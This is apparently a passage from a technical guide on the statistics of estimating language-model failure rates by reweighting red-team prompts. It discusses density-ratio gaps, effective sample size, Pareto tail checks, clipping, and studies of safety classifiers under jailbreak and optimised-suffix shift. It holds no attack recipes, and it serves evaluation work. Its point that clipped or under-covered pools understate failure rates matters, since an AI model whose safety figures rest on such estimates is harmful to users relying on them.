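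Across their experiments, they report that the problem appears once the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$ exceeds about 20 nats. It can also arise well below 20 nats if one distribution is much narrower than the other, as a red-team pool built around a few templates is likely to be. In the toy problem, for example, the divergence from $p$ to $q$ is only 13.3 nats, but the divergence from $q$ to $p$ is about 500 billion.

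Srivastava and colleagues give a second example with less extreme widths, where $p$ is a Gaussian centred on −1 with standard deviation 0.1 and $q$ is a Gaussian centred on 1 with standard deviation 0.2. A classifier separates them easily but gets the log ratio badly wrong. The true value is about +51 at the centre of $p$ and −199 at the centre of $q$, but a classifier that gives +10 and −10 can barely reduce its loss any further. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) also notes that even for one-dimensional Gaussians, the estimated ratio can be far below the true one where $q$ is near zero.

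Most proposed remedies, including the telescoping method that Rhodes and colleagues introduced, put other distributions between $p$ and $q$. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) still treats the chasm as a problem that such methods have to overcome.

### How many samples a large ratio needs

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit that applies to every estimator, not only classifiers. If a method computes a lower bound on the KL divergence from $N$ samples, and the bound is valid with high confidence for all possible distributions, then with high probability the bound is at most $\ln N$. This holds even if the method knows one of the two distributions exactly.

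To see the proof in terms of prompts, suppose we know $q$ exactly and have a log of $N$ natural prompts, none of which resembles the red team's. Users may never send such prompts, or each natural prompt may have a $1/N$ chance of being a random draw from $q$. In the second case, the log still has at least a 25% chance of containing no draws from $q$, and it then looks the same as in the first case. But in the second case $p(x)$ is at least $q(x)/N$ for every prompt, so $\ln(q/p)$ never exceeds $\ln N$. A method that reported a larger gap from this log would therefore be wrong too often in the second case.

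For 1,000 natural prompts, $\ln N$ is 6.9 nats, and for a million it is 13.8. We need 485 million prompts to guarantee a gap of 20 nats, and about $2\times10^{17}$ to guarantee 40. With a log of 10,000 natural prompts, we therefore can't rule out weights of around one in 10,000, even if the classifier puts them at $e^{-40}$. Separable data can still support an upper bound on the failure rate, though. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the theorem for when we have only samples from both distributions, as is usual in red teaming.

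The theorem applies only when the guarantee must hold for all distributions. If we can make assumptions about the distributions, we can need fewer samples. In the toy problem of Rhodes and colleagues, if we know that both distributions are Gaussian, we can fit a Gaussian to each set. With 10,000 samples, this gives each standard deviation to within about 1% and recovers almost exactly the coefficient that the classifier missed.

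This is the best argument for fitting two language models when the gap is wide. McAllester and Stratos suggest a similar approach for estimating large values of mutual information, a quantity closely related to the KL divergence. They estimate two entropies separately, each from how well a model predicts the data, and subtract one from the other. They acknowledge that the result has no guarantee, but in their experiments it did better than the lower-bound methods. Applying this approach to prompts assumes that the fine-tuned models are still accurate on text unlike anything in their training sets. A prompt log can't confirm this because it doesn't contain such text.

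A wide gap also limits how precisely the average log ratio can be estimated, even when both densities are known exactly. Amalanshu and colleagues consider averaging the log ratio over $N$ samples from a third distribution. They prove that a confidence interval valid for any such distribution will usually be at least $2S/N$ wide, where $S$ is the mean of the two KL divergences between the densities. With $S = 20$ nats and 100 samples, that is 0.4 nats. They call the bound weak and expect real intervals to be much wider.

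### Overfitting when the gap is small

A classifier can also separate the training prompts when the distributions overlap well. A flexible model can lower its training loss by making the estimated ratio as large as possible at each training point from the numerator distribution, as if the two distributions did not overlap. With the logistic loss, it can keep doing so indefinitely. Kato and Teshima (2020) studied this failure in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* and called it train-loss hacking.

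They demonstrated the problem with small photographs from CIFAR-10. The numerator was images of vehicles and the denominator was a mixture of vehicles and animals, so the true ratio was at most 2, or 0.7 nats, which is far too small to count as a density chasm. Neural networks trained on 1,000 images from each set still gave unstable estimates. Capping the ratio at 3 didn't solve the problem, because a model could still minimise the loss by assigning 3 to every training image from the numerator and 0 to every one from the denominator.

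In a second experiment, Kato and Teshima drew 1,000 samples from each of two Gaussians whose true density ratio is known. The Gaussians differed only by a shift of 1 in one dimension, which gives a KL divergence of half a nat. Kato and Teshima then added dimensions in which the two distributions were identical. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated ratio.

| Dimensions | Kernel method | Neural network | Neural network with their correction (best setting) |
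|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.38 | 1.27 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 1.79 | 8.72 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 1.72 | 4.85 | 1.63 |

Guessing a ratio of 1 everywhere would give an error of $e - 1$, or about 1.72, averaged over the denominator distribution. With 50 or more dimensions, the kernel method did no better than that guess, the plain neural network did much worse, and the corrected network was only about 6% better. The true log ratio is a linear function of one variable, so plain logistic regression would probably have done well. A flexible model is a disadvantage with so little data. Text embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

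Kato and Teshima's correction relies on a known upper limit for the ratio. The ratio $p/q$ of natural prompts to a failure-only pool has no upper limit, because harmless prompts have zero probability under $q$. The inverse ratio $q/p$ has a limit of 900,000 in the worked example, which is so loose that it is unlikely to constrain the model much.

A simpler precaution is to score each red-team prompt with a classifier trained on other search runs. If the training AUC is near 1 and the held-out AUC is near 0.5, the separation is due to overfitting. If both are near 1, the gap is real, and held-out scoring won't fix the weights.

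### Collapsed weights in safety-classifier embeddings

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, encountered the density-chasm problem with real prompts. To recalibrate a safety classifier after its traffic changed, Leong tried to weight 300 harmless prompts to resemble a new set of prompts. Leong estimated the weights with logistic regression on the classifier's embeddings and clipped them to between 0.1 and 10.

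The experiment covered four safety classifiers and three kinds of new prompt. This table gives the effective sample size of the 300 weighted prompts.

| Safety classifier | Embedding dimensions | Public jailbreaks | Paraphrased harmful requests | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 768 | 88 | 46 | 206 |
| Text-Moderation | 768 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4,096 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
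| ShieldGemma | 3,584 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The method failed for three of the four safety classifiers because logistic regression separated the old prompts from the new ones completely. It gave every old prompt almost no chance of belonging to the new set, and clipping then raised all 300 weights to 0.1. The effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, so it was $30^2/3 = 300$, the maximum possible. This did not reveal the failure, because equal weights always give the maximum, even when they carry no information.

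The same collapse in a failure-only pool would produce an estimated failure rate of 10%, because the average weight would be 0.1. Lowering the floor to 0.01 would change the estimate to 1%. It helps to check what share of the weights is at the clipping limit before looking at the effective sample size. For example, DeBERTa's effective sample size of 206 for optimised suffixes looks better than its 46 for paraphrases, but 92.7% of the suffix weights were at the floor.

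Leong also left out the correction for unequal set sizes. For sets of 300 and 200 prompts, the correction is a factor of 1.5, which is far too small to explain the collapse.

Part of the explanation is that there were more dimensions than prompts. A flat boundary in 768 dimensions can separate almost any 500 points, however we label them. Leong tested this by randomly splitting prompts from a single source into groups of 300 and 200, using Text-Moderation's embeddings. Logistic regression reached 94% accuracy on its training data, but its held-out AUC was 0.53, close to chance. Although the groups differed only by chance, 30% of the weights fell to the floor and the effective sample size dropped to 147. DeBERTa has the same number of dimensions but kept an effective sample size of about 289 in this test, so the geometry of the embeddings also matters. Leong didn't run the test on Llama Guard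 or ShieldGemma.

Reducing the number of dimensions reversed the collapse in some cases. Leong cut the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which they vary most. For public jailbreaks, the effective sample size fell from 300 to 19.6 for Llama Guard and to 85 for ShieldGemma, so the weights now differed from one another. The recalibrated classifiers were supposed to include the correct label in their set of possible answers 90% of the time. Llama Guard's rate rose from 55.5% to 88.5%, and ShieldGemma's rose from 69% to 89.5%.

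However, the fix was fragile, as ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 dimensions and Llama Guard's at 128. Leong measured the improvement in calibration only on public jailbreaks, not on paraphrases or optimised suffixes. All the old prompts were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the calibration figures combine the effects of a change in wording and a change in labels.

The new weights also couldn't be checked against the true ratio, which was unknown. Uneven weights show that the classifier no longer separates the sets completely, but they may still be wrong. The 32 dimensions kept 82% to 91% of the variance in the embeddings, and the discarded part may contain much of the difference between the two sets. The weights estimate the ratio between the 32-dimensional distributions, which can be much closer together than the original ones. Once their weights differed, Llama Guard's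 300 prompts were equivalent to only about 20 equally weighted ones.

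## Detecting when a few prompts dominate the estimate

Even with exact weights, the estimated failure rate can be far off if a handful of prompts have nearly all the weight. This is sometimes easy to detect from the weights, but in the worst cases the weights look normal.

### Effective sample size

The average of $n$ independent measurements, each with variance $\sigma^2$, has variance $\sigma^2/n$. If we give the measurements unequal weights $w_i$, the weighted average has variance

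$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}.$$

The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of equally weighted measurements that would have the same variance. Setting $\sigma^2/\mathrm{ESS}$ equal to this expression gives

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The ESS equals $n$ when all the weights are equal, and approaches 1 when one weight is much larger than all the others together.

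In a failure-only pool every measurement is 1, so the measurements have no variance. The estimate is the average weight, and its uncertainty comes from how much the weights vary. The ESS turns out to measure this too:

$$(\text{relative standard error})^2 = \frac{1}{\mathrm{ESS}} - \frac{1}{n}.$$

In a large pool, an ESS of 100 means a relative standard error of about 10%, and an ESS of 5 means about 45%.

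As the pool grows, ESS$/n$ approaches $(\mathbb{E}_q[w])^2/\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]$, which we call the usable fraction of the pool. Multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change this fraction, so for a failure-only pool we can divide the weights by the failure rate to make them average 1. The weights are then the density ratio of natural failures to the pool, and $p$ in the next calculation is the distribution of natural failures.

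### Normally distributed log weights

The log weight of a prompt is a sum over its tokens, so a normal distribution is a reasonable first approximation. If $\ln w$ is normal with variance $s^2$ over prompts drawn from $q$, the weights average 1 only when the mean of $\ln w$ is $-s^2/2$. The average squared weight is then $e^{s^2}$, so the usable fraction is $e^{-s^2}$.

Prompts drawn from $p$ tend to have larger weights than those drawn from $q$. The normal curve for $\ln w$ keeps the same width but shifts up by $s^2$, so its mean under $p$ is $+s^2/2$. This mean is the KL divergence $D$ from $p$ to $q$, so the AUC formula from the overlap check, $\Phi(\sqrt{D})$, becomes $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$.

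| s | KL (nats) | Best possible AUC | Usable fraction | Prompts for an ESS of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 37% | 270 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.92 | 1.8% | 5,500 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.012% | 810,000 |
| 6.32 | 20 | 0.999996 | 4 in 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |

The last row shows the gap that a difference of 0.2 nats per token produces over 100 tokens. Even in the second row, where an AUC of 0.92 leaves plenty of visible overlap between the two sets of prompts, 1,000 prompts with exact weights have an effective sample size of about 18.

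If the pool contains only failures, the AUC in the table is for distinguishing the pool from natural failures, not the AUC from the overlap check. A log rarely contains enough known failures to measure the AUC the table requires.

### How large a pool the gap requires

In *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015), the required number of samples is roughly

$$n \approx e^{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

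The threshold of $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ prompts isn't perfectly sharp. If $\ln w$ typically varies by $s$ around its mean under $p$, a pool of $n$ prompts is large enough when $\ln n$ exceeds $\mathrm{KL}$ by a few multiples of $s$. If $\ln n$ is below $\mathrm{KL}$ by a similar amount, the pool is too small, and even the average weight is unlikely to be close to its true value of 1.

At 20 nats the formula gives 485 million prompts, while the usable fraction suggests that a pool would need about 2 × 10¹⁷ prompts to reach an ESS of 1. The two figures differ because they depend on different prompts. The average weight comes mostly from prompts with log weights around +20, while the average squared weight comes mostly from prompts with log weights around +60. A pool of 485 million would almost never contain a prompt with a log weight near +60, but leaving such prompts out barely affects the estimate.

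*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) makes the same comparison for rare events in general. Measures based on squared weights are sensitive to a few very large weights. The KL divergence is less sensitive to them because it averages the logarithm of the weights. Its exponential is never larger than the requirement based on squared weights, and can be arbitrarily smaller. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives both quantities as necessary sample sizes, each for a different class of functions to be averaged.

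Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example that resembles a 100-token prompt. We toss a fair coin 100 times and reweight the results to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, which corresponds to about 3,700 repetitions, but the calculation from squared weights gives 2.8 million. So a low ESS is sometimes too pessimistic. Both requirements still grow exponentially with the gap, and neither is practical at 20 nats.

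For a rare event, Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the relevant divergence is the one from natural failures to $q$, since harmless prompts add nothing to the estimate. In the example with three kinds of prompt, that divergence is 4.0 nats, or about 55 draws, even though the divergence from all natural prompts is infinite.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that the estimate converges if and only if the weight of a random natural failure, divided by the true failure rate, becomes negligible compared with the pool size $n$.

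Their condition suggests a check that needs only a few known failures from a log. For a natural failure $x$, the quantity

$$\frac{w(x)}{n\,\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the failure rate, is the share of the rate that $x$ would contribute if it turned up in the pool once. Suppose a pool of 1,000 prompts gives an estimate of 10 failures per million, and a failure from the log has a weight of 0.02. Finding one prompt like it would have added 20 per million and tripled the estimate, so the pool is too small. Using the estimated rate for $\mu$ is fairly safe, because an estimate that is too low makes the share look larger and so makes a warning more likely.

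### Why a small standard error proves little

We can't compute the KL divergence without knowing $p$, so we have to judge the estimate from the weights in the pool. People usually estimate the variance from the sample and stop sampling when it is small enough.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this can't work in general. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below it, whatever $p$ and $q$ are. But an accurate estimate can require an arbitrarily large sample, so in some cases the test must pass before the estimate is accurate. Their bound on the sample size for passing the test is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem alone matters little for a real pool. The coin example is more worrying because the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout their plot of up to a million repetitions, including where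 the actual error was large.

This happens because the estimated variance uses the same weights as the estimate. If the pool lacks the prompts with large weights, both the estimate and its estimated variance are too small. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect, but have not proved, that self-normalised versions of the variance have the same flaw, and they expect estimates of the KL divergence to have it too.

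### Four checks on a finished pool

#### The share of the largest weight

Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest dividing the largest weight by the sum of all the weights and checking that the ratio is below, say, 0.01. They prove that a small ratio is necessary for convergence. They argue that it should also be sufficient in many natural cases, but they can't prove this in general.

If the log weights are normal, passing the threshold typically takes about 2,000 prompts at $s = 1$ and 70,000 at $s = 2$. Chatterjee and Diaconis define the criterion as an average over many repeated samples, but a red team has only one pool. Averaging the share across search runs comes closest to their definition, although a run of $m$ prompts can't have a share below $1/m$.

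A search often produces many copies of one jailbreak, each with a modest weight, so it makes sense to add up the weights of identical and nearly identical prompts before looking for the largest total.

#### ESS among failing prompts

In a failure-only pool, this is the ESS. If the pool contains harmless attempts, the ESS of the whole pool can be very misleading. Suppose a team made 5,000 attempts, of which 4,900 were harmless and had a weight of 1 each. Of the 100 failures, one has a weight of 1 and the other 99 have weights of 0.001. The ESS of the whole pool is about 4,900, but the ESS of the failures is 1.2, because one prompt supplies 91% of the estimated failure rate.

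Yang and colleagues split the variance of an importance-sampling estimate into two parts. The first depends on how often the event occurs in the sample, and the second on how uneven the weights are among the samples where it occurs. The ESS of the failures measures the second part. If we replace the 0 or 1 for each prompt with an elicitation probability, we should compute the ESS from the product of weight and probability instead of the weight alone.

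A low observed ESS indicates a problem but not its severity, because the formula never gives a value below 1. At a gap of 20 nats, 1,000 prompts have a true ESS of $4\times10^{-15}$, but the observed ESS would typically be about 2. At 4.5 nats, the true ESS is 0.12 and the observed ESS would be around 10.

#### The Pareto tail index

Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, look at how quickly the largest weights thin out. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the top of the sample. From a pool of $n$ prompts they take the largest $3\sqrt{n}$ weights or the top fifth, whichever is fewer, which means 20 weights out of 100 or about 95 out of 1,000. The fitted shape parameter $\hat k$ is larger when the tail is heavier. These are the thresholds in the October 2017 revision of their paper:

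| k̂ | What to expect |
|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Very stable estimates |
| 0.33 to 0.5 | Finite variance, but plain reweighting gets much noisier near 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Infinite variance, but usable estimates if the largest weights are smoothed |
| 0.7 to 1 | Convergence too slow to be practical, and unreliable error estimates |
| 1 or more | No finite mean, and possibly a large bias |

They recommend that software warn the user when the value is above 0.7. Weights easily become unstable. In their own example, they reweighted one exponential distribution to represent another, which most people wouldn't consider a difficult pair, and the plain estimates still made large jumps after 100,000 draws.

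The true weights of a red-team pool can't have an infinite mean, because a density ratio averages at most 1 over draws from $q$. A $\hat k$ above 1 therefore means that the pool is too small to show where the tail ends, or that the weights are wrong. Similarly, when the log weights are normal, all moments of the weights are finite, so $\hat k$ would fall to 0 in a large enough pool, but it can be high in a pool of realistic size. Vehtari and colleagues recommend using the value of $\hat k$ itself instead of asking whether the variance is finite.

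The warning is harder to trigger with a small pool of prompts, because Vehtari and colleagues reduce noise by pulling $\hat k$ towards 0.5, as if adding ten extra weights' worth of evidence for that value. With 100 prompts, this lowers a fitted value of 0.8 to 0.7, which is the warning threshold.

In a mixed pool, it is better to fit the tail to the failing prompts only. The version of $\hat k$ that Vehtari and colleagues suggest for the quantity being estimated would hardly differ from the $\hat k$ of the whole pool. It multiplies each weight by $\sqrt{1+f^2}$ when $f$ can be zero, and that factor is 1 for a harmless prompt and only 1.41 for a failing one.

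#### Agreement between independent search runs

The first three checks treat the prompts as independent, but prompts from an adaptive search aren't. We can allow for this by running the search several times from scratch with different random seeds, calculating the failure rate separately for each run, and comparing the results on a logarithmic scale. We can also recalculate the overall estimate leaving out one run at a time. If dropping one run out of ten cuts the estimate by 90%, the estimate depends mostly on that run.

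Reporting the median of runs that disagree makes the estimate worse. Suppose each run finds 1,000 prompts at a gap of 20 nats, with exact weights that should average 1. By a rough calculation, the average weight is about 0.002 in the median run and between about 0.0003 and 0.04 in four runs out of five. That is a hundredfold range, and nearly all the runs are too low. The mean over runs is correct on average, although it depends on rare runs with huge values.

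Agreement between runs can mislead as well. In Owen's example with two Gaussian variables, an adaptive search settles on one of two equally likely kinds of failure. Ten such runs would each give an estimate of about half the true rate, so the estimates would agree closely even though some runs found one kind of failure and some the other. We should also compare which prompts have the most weight in each run. If all ten runs use the same attacker model and templates, even that comparison may miss a kind of failure that none of them can reach.

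### Failures that the search never produced

All four checks use only the prompts in the pool. If natural use leads to a kind of failure that the search never produced, no prompt in the pool carries weight for it, and the checks can all still pass.

Chatterjee and Diaconis construct a case where this is very likely to happen unless the pool is huge. In terms of prompts, the search chooses evenly among a million prompts, all of which cause the failure. Half of natural failures come from one particular prompt, and the other half are spread evenly over the rest. Relative to the failure rate, each ordinary prompt then has a weight of about 0.5, and the special one has a weight of about 500,000. A pool of 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of missing the special prompt. If it does, all its weights are equal, the largest share is 0.001, the ESS is the full 1,000, and independent runs agree, but the estimate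 is half the true rate.

The omission can even improve the check results. In the three-kinds example, a pool of 100 has an ESS of 1.2 if it contains the ordinary question once and about 11 if it misses it. A perfect ESS can also mean that clipping has made all the weights equal, as happened with three of Leong's safety classifiers.

If the search produces a kind of failure with probability $r$ per draw, $n$ independent draws miss it with probability about $e^{-nr}$. Beh and colleagues use this calculation to show that when the search produces a failure far less often than natural use does, there are sample sizes at which counting failures in natural prompts works and reweighting doesn't.

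Since $r$ is unknown for a failure nobody has seen, the only way to detect the omission is to look outside the pool. We can take known failures from production logs, user complaints and incident reports, then check whether the pool contains anything similar and what share of the estimate each failure would have contributed.

### Two experiments with exact weights

Two experiments from 2026 show how much error uneven weights can cause by themselves. In both, the researchers could compute the probability of every output under $p$ and under $q$, so none of the error came from estimating the ratio. Both experiments vary a language model's outputs for given prompts, not the prompts themselves, so their error rates don't carry over to red-team pools. Both also built $q$ by modifying the model, which keeps it much closer to $p$ than a search for jailbreaks is to ordinary use.

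#### Iterative Unalignment

Yang and colleagues wanted to estimate how often a model produces a rare output, such as a particular word within the next 50 tokens. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce that output more often, samples from the copy, and reweights the samples to represent the original model.

A copy trained only to produce the event tends to settle on a few ways of doing so. Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty for moving away from the original model and use ESS to set its strength. The penalty gets stronger when the ESS falls below a target and weaker when it rises above it. They use the ESS of all outputs until about 10% of them contain the event, and the ESS of the event alone after that. When they tried a fixed penalty, one that was too weak let the copy collapse onto a few outputs and made the estimates far too low, while one that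 was too strong left the event too rare to sample.

They treat ESS as rough feedback and warn that it can stay high even when the copy misses whole families of events. In a toy example, they estimated from small samples how uneven the weights were. The estimate was least reliable when coverage was worst, because most samples missed the poorly covered region and gave a value far below the true one.

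Yang and colleagues report the error that 95% of their estimates stay within, measured in factors of ten, and count an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong. Mean squared relative error is a poor choice for rare events because an estimate of zero has an error of only 1, while an estimate ten times too high has an error of 81. In one of their tests, the event with the worst estimates showed the largest apparent improvement over ordinary sampling by that measure, because most of its estimates were too low.

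The test covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which have about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For single-word events on GPT-2 with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, 95% of estimates from 128 outputs were within a factor of about 15. For 50-token outputs and probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 1,100 outputs to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten, while ordinary sampling needed 92 million. Ordinary sampling took more than 800 times as much compute as the method, even counting the compute used to train the copy.

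The savings were much smaller for events that could happen in several ways. The method needed up to 2,090 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling when three words had to appear in a fixed order, but at most 196 times fewer when they could appear in any order. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the need to cover every ordering. A chatbot's natural failures probably take many more forms than the six orderings of three words, and red teams don't normally adjust their search to keep the ESS high.

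#### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compares reweighting with extrapolation. It studies how often versions of Qwen3-8B still write insecure code for a fixed prompt after security fine-tuning. In one case, the model fails if it compares two secret tokens with a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information.

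To make failures common, they measured how fine-tuning had changed the probability of each token and applied that change in reverse, as strongly as necessary. They sampled 1,024 outputs from the amplified model and made two estimates from them. For the first, they reweighted the failures to represent the original model. For the second, they measured the failure rate and the slope of its logarithm against amplification strength, then extended a straight line with that slope back to the original model. They also tried reweighting with an amplification strength chosen by a pilot experiment, which needed three to four times as many labelled outputs.

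They tested the estimates on 41 failure rates that they had also measured by direct counting. For the 29 that involved short expressions, where the failure takes a single form, all the methods did well. The typical error was a factor of 1.36 for extrapolation, 1.35 for reweighting, and 1.19 for reweighting with the pilot.

The other 12 involved whole functions, which can fail in several ways. The typical errors were again similar, between 1.30 and 1.42, but some of the reweighted estimates were far from the direct count. The next table shows seven of the 12, with each estimate divided by the direct count. Coverage is the share of the directly counted failures whose program also appeared among the amplified failures.

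| Coverage | Failures counted directly | Extrapolation | Reweighting | Reweighting with pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 0% | 5 | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| 12% | 8 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 61% | 23 | 1.26 | 4.56 | 1.58 |
| 90% | 20 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| 94% | 18 | 1.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 37 | 1.21 | 0.94 | 1.01 |

In the first row, both reweighted estimates are more than 60 times too low. The 95% interval for plain reweighting runs from 0.008 to 0.02 times the direct count. It is narrow enough that an analyst would trust the estimate, even though the interval's upper end is 50 times too low. In the second row, a rare failure that appeared once pushed the estimate to 11 times the direct count, but the interval runs from 0.19 to 52 times the count, wide enough that an analyst would notice the problem. The second row is also the least certain, because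 its direct count contains only five failures.

Coverage is low in the second and third rows because amplification produced almost none of the kind of program that failed in the two direct counts. The task was to read a file without letting it run code, and a model would normally fail by using an unsafe loader. All the failures in the direct counts used the safe loader but didn't catch an error that a malicious file causes, which is enough to fail the test. A red team could easily have the same problem, with a pool full of one kind of failure while users mostly run into another.

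Reichherzer and colleagues also varied the strength of amplification. At two steps above the normal setting, all 35 estimates in this test were within a factor of three of the direct counts. At three steps, the typical error was still only 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. One piece of code, which had supplied 99.1% of that estimate at two steps, was missing from the sample at three. They ran this test with only one random seed, so another run might have missed a different failure or none.

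Extrapolation avoided the largest misses, and its estimates were within a factor of three for 37 of the 41 rates. But it relies on the logarithm of the failure rate continuing to follow a straight line. On one further task, where 698 of the 1,024 amplified outputs failed, extrapolation would have given estimates 10.8 and 71 times too high, while reweighting was within 6% of the count. Reichherzer and colleagues exclude such cases with a cap on the amplified failure rate, but they added the cap after obtaining the direct counts for that task. They also chose the function tasks by hand, favouring ones that can fail in several ways, so the share of bad misses is weak evidence of how common they would be elsewhere.

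## Clipping, mixing and coarser features: repairs for moderate gaps

When the weights are uneven but red-team and natural prompts still overlap, several repairs can reduce the noise in the estimate. Most do so by changing the weights, which introduces bias. Capping the weights makes the estimated failure rate too low, and weighting prompts by topic usually makes it too high.

### Capping the largest weights

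The simplest repair, clipping, replaces every weight above a cap $c$ with $c$. If $\mu$ is the true failure rate, the plain average over the pool then converges to

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\min(w,c)\,f] = \mu - \mathbb{E}_q[\max(w-c,\,0)\,f].$$

The last term is never negative, so clipping can only lower the estimate.

In the example with three kinds of prompt, a cap of 0.001 changes only the weight of the ordinary question, which drops from 0.01 to 0.001. The estimate becomes 0.90 × 0.0000011 + 0.09 × 0.00011 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000021, or 21 failures per million, when the true rate is 111 per million. This error makes the model look safer than it is, and it is hard to notice. A clipped prompt contributes $c\,q(x)$ however often users type it, so the estimate would still be 21 per million if the ordinary question became ten times as common.

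Mean squared error can make clipping look better than it is. With 100 draws and exact weights, the unclipped estimate has a standard error of about 99 per million. Clipping reduces the standard error to 10 per million but makes the estimate 90 per million too low on average. The root mean squared error is therefore slightly lower with clipping (91 per million) than without it (99 per million), even though the clipped estimate typically falls between 11 and 31 per million, well below the true value.

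Vehtari and colleagues build on a rule by Ionides that raises the cap as the pool grows. For $n$ prompts with average weight $\bar w$, the cap is $\sqrt{n}\,\bar w$, so no prompt can contribute more than $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the unclipped total. Suppose a pool of 100 contains ninety optimised strings, nine role-plays and one ordinary question. The unclipped estimate is exactly right, but the rule sets the cap at 0.0011, which lowers the estimate to 22 per million. The bias disappears once the pool has about 8,100 prompts, because the cap then exceeds 0.01.

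The amount that clipping removes depends on the gap between the pool and natural failures. The next table assumes normal log weights, a pool of 1,000 prompts, and a cap of $\sqrt{1000}$ (about 32) times the true average weight.

| Gap (nats) | Share of the true rate that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | More than 99.9% |
| 2 | 87% |
| 4.5 | 49% |
| 20 | 0.8% |

In practice the bias at large gaps is worse than this, because the average weight in the pool is usually below the true average, so the rule sets a lower cap.

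Clipping is guaranteed to bias the estimate downward only for the plain average. If the pool includes harmless attempts and we divide by the sum of the weights, clipping the weights of harmless prompts shrinks the denominator and can raise the estimate. This can easily happen because harmless prompts that resemble ordinary use often have the largest weights.

### Pareto smoothing

Clipping gives all the largest weights the same value, even if some should be much larger than others. Pareto smoothing spreads them out. It starts from the tail fit that produces $\hat k$, then sorts the $M$ largest weights and replaces the $z$-th smallest of them with

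$$u + \frac{\sigma}{\hat k}\left[\left(1-\frac{z-\tfrac12}{M}\right)^{-\hat k}-1\right],$$

where $u$ is the threshold at which the tail begins and $\sigma$ is the fitted scale. With $M = 20$ and $\hat k = 0.7$, the three largest weights become $17.5\sigma$, $7.3\sigma$ and $4.7\sigma$ above the threshold. Vehtari and colleagues found that this reduces the bias compared with clipping, and that the bias of clipping grows faster as the tail gets heavier.

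The bias is still usually downward. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes the method as shrinking the largest weights towards values consistent with the fitted curve. *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide to reusing samples from gravitational-wave analyses, calls the bias small and often acceptable because smoothing affects only the tail. But a failure rate may come almost entirely from the tail, as in the three-kinds example, so this argument is much less reassuring there.

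Smoothing also can't make up for prompts missing from the pool. As a last step, Vehtari and colleagues cap every smoothed weight at the largest original weight. If 100 draws miss the ordinary question, the largest weight is 0.00011, so the smoothed estimate can't exceed about 23 per million, whatever curve we fit.

By a rough calculation, a pool of 1,000 prompts with normally distributed log weights gives a $\hat k$ of about 0.3 at a gap of 0.5 nats, about 0.7 at 2 nats, and more than 1 at 4.5 nats. Since 0.7 is the usual limit for $\hat k$, smoothing is useful up to a gap of about 2 nats, provided we first merge near-copies of the same jailbreak.

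### Adding natural prompts to the pool

A defensive mixture changes the samples themselves. We draw a share $L$ of the prompts from natural use and the rest from the red team, run the model on all of them, and weight each prompt by

$$w_L(x) = \frac{p(x)}{L\,p(x) + (1-L)\,q(x)} \le \frac{1}{L}.$$

In their work on control systems, *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) show that no weight can exceed $1/L$, because the denominator is at least $L\,p(x)$. If the search produces some natural failure a thousand times less often than users do, that failure's weight is 1,000 without mixing and 9.9 with mixing at $L = 0.1$. The estimate is unbiased if the weights are exact and the natural prompts that don't cause failures count as zeros in the average.

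Since no weight exceeds $1/L$, the average of $w_L^2 f$ is at most $\mu/L$. Counting failures on natural prompts has a variance of about $\mu$ per prompt. A mixture with exact weights and $L = 0.1$ therefore needs at most about ten times as many runs as direct counting, however poor the red team's coverage is.

Mixing is no better than direct counting for failures that the search never produces. For these failures, $q(x)=0$ and the weight is exactly $1/L$, so their estimated rate is their count divided by the number of natural prompts. Suppose the budget is 10,000 runs, $L$ is 0.1, and the search misses failures that occur 100 times per million natural prompts. The 1,000 natural prompts in the budget have about a 10% chance of containing one. If one turns up, the estimate is 1,000 per million, ten times too high.

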